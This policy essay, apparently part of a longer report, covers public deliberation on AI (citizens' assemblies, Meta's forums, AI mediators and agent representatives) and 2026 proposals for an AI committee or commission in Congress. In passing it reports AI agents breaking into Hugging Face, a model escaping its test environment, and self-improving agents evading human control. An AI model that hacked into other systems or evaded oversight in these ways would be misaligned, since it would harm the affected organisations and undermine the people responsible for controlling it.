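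Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had meanwhile asked business, education and consumer advocates to end a two-year stalemate over the law. In March 2026 they agreed on a plan to replace it, as TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reported. It is unclear whether the poll influenced them. The law was due to take effect in June, so the negotiators, unlike the poll's participants, had a deadline.

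Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI provides the best evidence on polarisation over AI itself. It had 1,529 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,094, who answered the same survey twice without taking part in the discussions. Goyal and colleagues found that participants' opinions became less spread out on 40 of the 44 questions, but the same happened in the control group on nearly all the questions. The typical reduction was 9.3 percent among participants and 5.8 percent in the control group, so more than half of the apparent convergence might have happened without any discussion. Organisers who survey only participants could easily attribute all of the convergence to the dialogue.

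Deliberation also changed which participants favoured a proposal more than others. Goyal and colleagues compared pairs of participants before and after the event, counting how often the one who had favoured a proposal more ended up favouring it less than the other. Their results imply that on a typical question about 34 of every 100 pairs swapped places in this way, compared with 31 in the control group. The difference was consistent across questions but small. It suggests that some people reconsidered their views instead of all drifting towards the average together.

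More information doesn't reliably push people towards either side of the AI dispute. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants in another controlled deliberative poll, on the use of AI in public decisions, grew more supportive as they learned about specific uses. The recruits in Britain's GM debate, however, had grown more worried as they learned.

### Whether anyone acted on the results

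AI companies have been more willing to consult the public than to be bound by the results. Landemore reviews their attempts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff. In January 2026, however, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written with help from outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, but according to Landemore, who advised the programme, the results never matched the company's reach.

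Participants in an earlier exercise on AI risks ranked worries about overbearing regulation lowest (Collective Intelligence Project, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*). Six of them met OpenAI to discuss their concerns, though such a meeting obliges a company to do very little.

Governments have also made a few attempts at public deliberation. Washington, D.C. began using an AI-assisted deliberation platform in city proceedings in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). University researchers, not Congress, organised what Zhang's *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024) calls the first national public assembly on AI governance. Unless an official sponsor has promised at least to answer its recommendations, an assembly depends on politicians noticing them.

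### AI as mediator

Deliberation is expensive, and moderators can attend to only so many people. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published experiments with the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that the better argument should prevail over coercion and bargaining power. Participants give their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts statements the group might accept. The participants criticise the drafts, and the model revises them in response. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, participants rated the model's statements as more acceptable than those of human mediators, and the final versions still represented minority views.

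People may find a statement acceptable because it resolves a disagreement or because it avoids one. The ratings alone don't show which, and AI makes agreeable wording easy to produce. The method would be more convincing if participants had to accept a trade-off, such as slower medical progress in return for more testing.

### AI agents that speak for people

Other researchers have given AI a larger role. On *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform, AI agents deliberate on behalf of people who aren't there. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested a similar idea on AI policy. In its system, an agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts the group's policy.

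In the first version, agents representing simulated people had to write rules for swarms of AI agents. They agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible moment. Anthis and colleagues therefore gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. On privacy, for example, the agents had to divide the budget between limits on government surveillance and three other measures. The agents then disagreed, which is good evidence that they had agreed earlier because the task was vague.

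The researchers measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched their preference. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chooses 25 percent for everything, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half of their sum is 20, so the match is 100 − 20 = 80 points. In 5,947 simulated discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. A well-informed campaign could exploit all of these effects, even if each person were limited to one agent.

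In one experiment, 746 Americans tried three procedures for writing a policy. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent represented them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 with direct discussion, 6.9 with representation and 6.1 with the single AI. Using a longer questionnaire, Anthis and colleagues calculate that representation recovered 68 percent of the satisfaction lost by moving from direct discussion to the single AI. Using the simple ratings, the figure is about half. Participants judged representation and direct discussion about equally fair.

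The experiment can't show whether agents could replace a citizens' assembly, because no human in it talked to another human. When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans, respondents split evenly on whether they would prefer it to having an agent. Four in five respondents were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate the agents.

Agents seem especially unsuited to reducing dislike between opponents. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the warmer feelings in Dallas partly to people meeting on equal terms, working together on questions for the experts and getting to know one another over a weekend. A person who reads an agent's report afterwards does none of these things. Using AI companies' models to decide how to regulate AI companies is also awkward, particularly when three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run them.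 Most of the researchers on the November study work for Google DeepMind.

### What to ask an assembly

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes asking an assembly how much risk society should accept and for what purposes, and later whether institutions had acted legitimately. An assembly could also decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. The paper argues that a random group of citizens is poorly suited to working out how a model escaped its test environment, because such work needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information.

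The trade-off between caution and a national lead in AI would suit an assembly because it depends partly on values. Guthrie's supporters could explain what they think would happen if China overtook the United States, and Amodei's supporters could describe how they would slow development without letting China take the lead. Participants could question both groups.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly on the same issue. It compares the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that the others will. Landemore and Tang think governments and laboratories would likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a risky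 lead, but would need outside evaluators to verify that everyone was slowing down, and an assembly independent of companies and governments as a witness that all sides could believe.

The assurance that the proposal offers won't help if the American or Chinese government would rather win the AI race than share a slowdown, because that government would break the agreement even if it trusted the other side. Vance's rejection of a "one-world governance structure" suggests that the present administration would not defer to such an assembly. The assembly's findings might still influence voters in democracies.

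### Whether the dispute belongs in politics

Some critics think deliberation is the wrong remedy however well organisers design it. In a tradition that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, democracy is a competition for votes, valuable because it lets power change hands peacefully. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner called the hope that the public would make thoughtful policy decisions a "pipe dream". On this view, people who want AI regulation should pursue it by trying to win elections.

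Other objections concern people with less power. Anthis and colleagues cite critics who argue that deliberation, like ordinary politics, favours speakers with more status and information. A call for calm discussion can also suit those who benefit from delay. AI Now made this complaint about the Senate forums, and it would apply equally to an assembly that a government convened to avoid a vote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and should study the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour. Unlike an assembly that disbands after a few weekends, a union or campaign group can remind a politician of a broken promise at the next election.

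This objection is serious for AI. Two-thirds of Americans already want more regulation, so safety advocates lack organised pressure more than they lack public support. An assembly that reached the same conclusion as the polls would add little, and the months spent on it could have gone into passing a bill.

The complaint about smoothing over conflict is weaker against deliberative polls, which don't ask anyone to agree. At Meta's 2022 forum on virtual reality, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions, compared with only two in the control group. Legislators can therefore use a poll to see which disagreements remain after a fair hearing, but they will still have to settle those themselves. Deliberative polls also give some reason to doubt Posner's pessimism. In Dallas, Republicans and Democrats both abandoned positions that their parties' candidates were campaigning on, although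 most of them had returned to those positions ten months later, during an election campaign.

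## Proposals for an AI committee or commission in the US Congress

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress and outside experts proposed several forums that would sit inside Congress or report directly to it, so that lawmakers would hear the arguments. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, depends on politicians who may ignore it. By early December, Congress had created none of the proposed committees. The main national agreement on frontier AI was a voluntary pact between six companies and President Trump.

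### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

At the end of September, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety pact. Its four points focus on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation, and an independent committee of board members would review reports on the controls.

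On paper, these promises go further than California's SB 53, which requires no audits. But Trump announced no way to enforce them and called them "morally binding". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors, but he did not name the FTC, which could have enforced NTIA's privacy codes against companies that adopted them.

Only companies signed the White House pact, not campaign groups or independent researchers. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, although both had signed the European Union's code of practice. Meta signed the pact but had refused the European code, which was backed by law. This suggests Meta expected the pact to constrain it much less.

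Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the pact "a start", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the pact in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

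The strongest evidence against self-policing is a New York Times report, published as the companies signed, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the report is right, some employees saw the problem but lacked the power to fix it. The promise to empower oversight staff addresses that weakness, but the public has no reliable way to check whether a company keeps that promise.

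Even without a federal law, the companies face legal risks. OpenAI is defending a class action over the break-in, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Clear federal rules on liability might therefore benefit them, which would give them a reason to take part in a forum in Congress.

### What each proposal would create

In October Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, proposed a commission that would combine politicians with outsiders. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, would include the leaders of the main congressional committees concerned, former officials, AI developers, other companies, public-interest groups and independent experts. They would answer four questions:

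- What should the federal government do about AI risk, and what abilities does it need to build?
- What are developers and the businesses that use their models responsible for, and how should the government enforce this?
- How should companies, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

The commission would have six months to produce its first report. Baird wanted Congress to require independent reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review without waiting for that report.

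Senators have mostly proposed committees of their own members. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wanted a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He asked for a "day-one plan" that included outside evaluation of AI models, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

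Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee with members from both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that the committee would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan bills, while existing committees would continue to oversee the industry. Van Hollen's own legislative agenda includes mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until it lost its funding in 1995.

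In early December Elissa Slotkin proposed another joint committee, this one devoted to AI safety and modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that she also called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models and on new data centres. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* for a joint committee to address the danger of AI that automates AI research. Baird is a senior fellow there, so the centre's experts have proposed two different forums.

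The only new forum members of Congress have launched is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group that cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Representative George Whitesides, 2026) lists three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, which Smalley considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulation (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Including the co-chairs, the caucus has 21 Democrats and eight Republicans.

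| Forum | Members | Task and powers | Party balance | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baird's commission | Senior members of Congress, former officials, companies, public-interest groups, experts | Recommend a role for government and rules for developers | Bipartisan, no ratio given | First report within six months |
| Hickenlooper's Senate select committee | Senators | Help the Senate keep up with AI, alongside existing committees | Not specified | Suggested for the new Congress |
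| Van Hollen's joint committee | Senators and representatives | Develop bipartisan bills | Bipartisan | Part of his plan as majority leader |
| Slotkin's joint committee | Senators and representatives | Deal with AI safety, on the atomic energy model | Bipartisan | Proposed in December 2026 |
| House caucus | 29 representatives | Draft and endorse bills, brief members after incidents; no formal powers | 21 Democrats, 8 Republicans | Launched on 19 November 2026 |

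The caucus looks weak in the table, but its members hold opposing views on AI regulation. They include Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Jay Obernolte, who supported a moratorium on state AI laws. It also plans to bring developers, experts and officials together for briefings whenever a serious AI incident occurs. If members start from the same facts about an incident such as a break-in, they should have less to argue about, though they may still disagree about what to do.

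### What it would take to set one up

The president cannot veto a committee that Congress sets up under its own rules. The Senate can create a select committee by passing a resolution, and the two chambers can create a joint committee in a similar way. A commission like Baird's normally needs a law, so Trump could veto the bill creating it. Congress would also need to pass a law to give a joint committee a legal right to information from AI companies or agencies.

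Senate Democrats need Republican votes for most of these options. Hickenlooper expects them to hold as many as 56 seats, but ending debate usually takes 60 votes. Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, reports Van Hollen's complaint that the Senate "moves like a glacier". Van Hollen wants to change its procedures so that bills opposed by powerful companies cannot stall indefinitely.

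Some Republicans might help create a new committee. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported in September that John Thune, the party's Senate leader, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". Mike Rounds, one of the Republican hosts of the Insight Forums, joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in asking the administration for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. But Republicans who support guardrails in general may not vote for a new committee under a Democratic majority.

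Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how best to act. Their leadership contest may decide this. On 23 November, Giella cited a count of 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three who opposed Schumer without naming a choice, and about 31 who were undecided or unclear. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had spent months preparing AI legislation with the incoming committee chairs, so his victory would probably mean relying more on existing committees. Those committees will also be able to act quickly, since Democrats will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

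### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The committee Slotkin took as her model was far more powerful than an ordinary joint committee. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also put the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the nuclear programme. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber, however large its majority in Congress.

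The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write bills and send them to both chambers, while most joint committees can only study a subject. Nearly every bill on atomic energy had to go through it, and if the House and Senate passed different versions, its members usually negotiated the final text. The Atomic Energy Act also required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so its members learned secrets that most of their colleagues never heard. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

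A joint committee on AI would struggle to get information comparable to what the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received. In 1946 the government owned the nuclear laboratories and materials, so Congress could order an agency to report. Private companies own today's frontier models, so an AI committee would depend on what they chose to reveal, unless it used subpoenas or a new law required them to report.

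The atomic energy committee is a less reassuring precedent on safety because its members repeatedly pressed for faster nuclear development. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, its chairman, Brien McMahon, urged President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. In the 1950s Democrats and Republicans on the committee argued over whether the government or private companies should build nuclear power stations, but both wanted more of them. The committee also backed a 1957 law that capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident.

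Critics charged that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had come to promote the industry it was supposed to oversee. Several leading members came from states with large nuclear facilities, and secrecy made it hard for outsiders to challenge them. By the 1970s opponents of nuclear power were demanding to be heard elsewhere. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion. In 1977 the House moved its share of the joint committee's work to ordinary committees, and Congress abolished the joint committee later that year.

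Slotkin is partly right that the country put limits on nuclear power, but the committee she wants to copy probably did more to speed up the technology than to limit it. Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave its members a strong reason to do so, and rivalry with China could easily have the same effect on an AI committee. Safety advocates should therefore worry about requiring every AI bill to pass through a single committee. They could ask for a joint committee that drafts bills and sees confidential information, while other committees can still advance their own bills.

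The party limits kept the majority from taking over. If Democrats held 56 Senate seats, five of nine places would give them almost exactly their share of the chamber. But the limits did not help people who opposed both parties' enthusiasm for nuclear power.

### When commissions change policy

Commissions usually draw on people outside Congress and disband after they report. The best-known example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Congress created in late 2002 after the White House initially resisted the idea. It had five Republicans and five Democrats, none of whom held public office. The commission could subpoena documents and testimony, but neither party's members could issue a subpoena alone. It published a unanimous report in July 2004, and by the end of that year Congress had adopted its central recommendation by creating a director of national intelligence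 to coordinate the spy agencies.

Baird credits some of this success to earlier work by the Markle Foundation, which she ran at the time. In April 2002 the foundation convened a task force, which took six months to design a new system for sharing intelligence. Agencies began to use the ideas, and the official commission later adopted them. Baird has an interest in this account, but it suggests that a small group can produce something useful in six months. However, the task force worked mainly on how agencies should share information, which is roughly one of the four questions Baird would give an AI commission, and the law did not pass until December 2004.

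*Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), by the political scientist Jordan Tama, examines when commissions matter. Tama argues that a commission can drive reform after a crisis, even though politicians often appoint commissions to deflect blame or delay action. After a crisis the public wants action, and a report signed by members of both parties gives politicians political cover to support reform. For example, the Hart-Rudman commission proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001, but Congress created a homeland security department only after the September 11 attacks.

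Baird's other precedent fits this pattern better than it supports her argument. She praises a post-Cold War commission for urging intelligence agencies to focus on threats such as terrorism, years before most Americans took those threats seriously. The commission's advice was good, but the agencies still needed a major reorganisation after 2001.

Whether AI has reached its crisis is debatable. Baird thinks developers' own warnings should be enough, and those warnings have clearly alarmed the public. But the break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, while the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. An AI commission appointed now might have its main effect later, by giving Congress a detailed plan to adopt after an accident. Tama's cases also concern national security, where reform mostly changes how the government is organised, whereas a law on frontier AI would impose costs on companies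 that can lobby against it.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, which also included people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Its final report in 2021 mostly recommended ways to strengthen American AI, such as more research funding and more technical staff in government. Congress put a number of the recommendations into defence laws, and the hosts of the Insight Forums took their target for AI spending from the commission.

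The commission has a good record, but on tasks that industry and the armed forces already favoured, so it doesn't show that a commission could persuade Congress to restrain the same companies. A court ruled that the commission was subject to federal open-meetings and records laws only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. A new commission could avoid a similar dispute by holding public hearings from the start.

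### Turf and delay

Any new AI committee would take attention, and perhaps bills, away from the committees that handle commerce, defence and the courts. Their Democratic chairs will have just regained control in January and will not want to give it up. Even the 9/11 Commission met the same resistance when it called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested, as one option, a joint committee on the old atomic energy model. Congress adopted much of the commission's advice on reorganising the executive branch but never created that committee.

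Van Hollen and Hickenlooper have tried to avoid the problem by promising that existing committees would keep an important role. This makes their proposals easier to pass, but it also makes the new committee more likely to hold hearings while existing committees decide what becomes law. The Senate Intelligence Committee is a possible model for a compromise. It reserves some seats for members of other committees with an interest in its work, such as Armed Services and Judiciary, and gives the majority only one more seat than the minority.

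A new forum could also become a reason to put off legislation, as critics said of the Insight Forums. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology and "elusive" consensus had made the House task force's proposals obsolete, less than two years after they were published. That conclusion may have suited Johnson, since his party's president opposed legislation, but a slow report on AI does go out of date quickly. If Congress created Baird's commission in January and appointed its members immediately, the first report would arrive in July. Congress should therefore keep working on narrow bills, such as mandatory evaluations, while a forum considers harder questions.

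Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the federal government could legally order an industry-wide pause. O'Connor expected narrower restraints instead.

### Industry money and reluctant opponents

Thomas Massie doubts that any forum in Congress would help. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, arguing that only a president and cabinet could break the industry's influence. Members of an AI committee would still need campaign money, and a super PAC would know which few legislators to target. But Massie's remedy is unavailable while Trump opposes regulation, and the midterms showed that the industry's money does not reliably win elections. Commissioners who never run for office would be less exposed to pressure from donors, but they could still have investments or jobs in AI, so the rules on conflicts of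 interest would matter as much as the party balance.

Opponents of regulation may not want to join. Slotkin tied her committee to a pause and told TIME that "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing". Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". A Republican leader could reasonably read that as an invitation to help Democrats win in 2028. Baird's tone is less partisan, but she thinks the debate about whether government needs to act "should be over", and many opponents would want to reopen it. Conveners can fairly limit a forum to how AI should be regulated, but they should not then claim that both sides agreed to its conclusions.

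A committee with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still leave out one side of the dispute over AI regulation. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) distinguishes an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, who want to slow AI and curb large technology companies, from a coalition of pragmatists in both parties who want to speed up its adoption. The centre prefers the pragmatists, so its labels are not neutral, but the division is real. Since party leaders could fill every seat from either group, they would do better to choose some members for their positions on regulation as well as their party.

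Opponents of AI regulation can comfortably fall back on Trump's veto until January 2029, because overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers. But many of them also want state AI laws pre-empted, which requires an act of Congress, and from January they will need Democratic votes to pass one.
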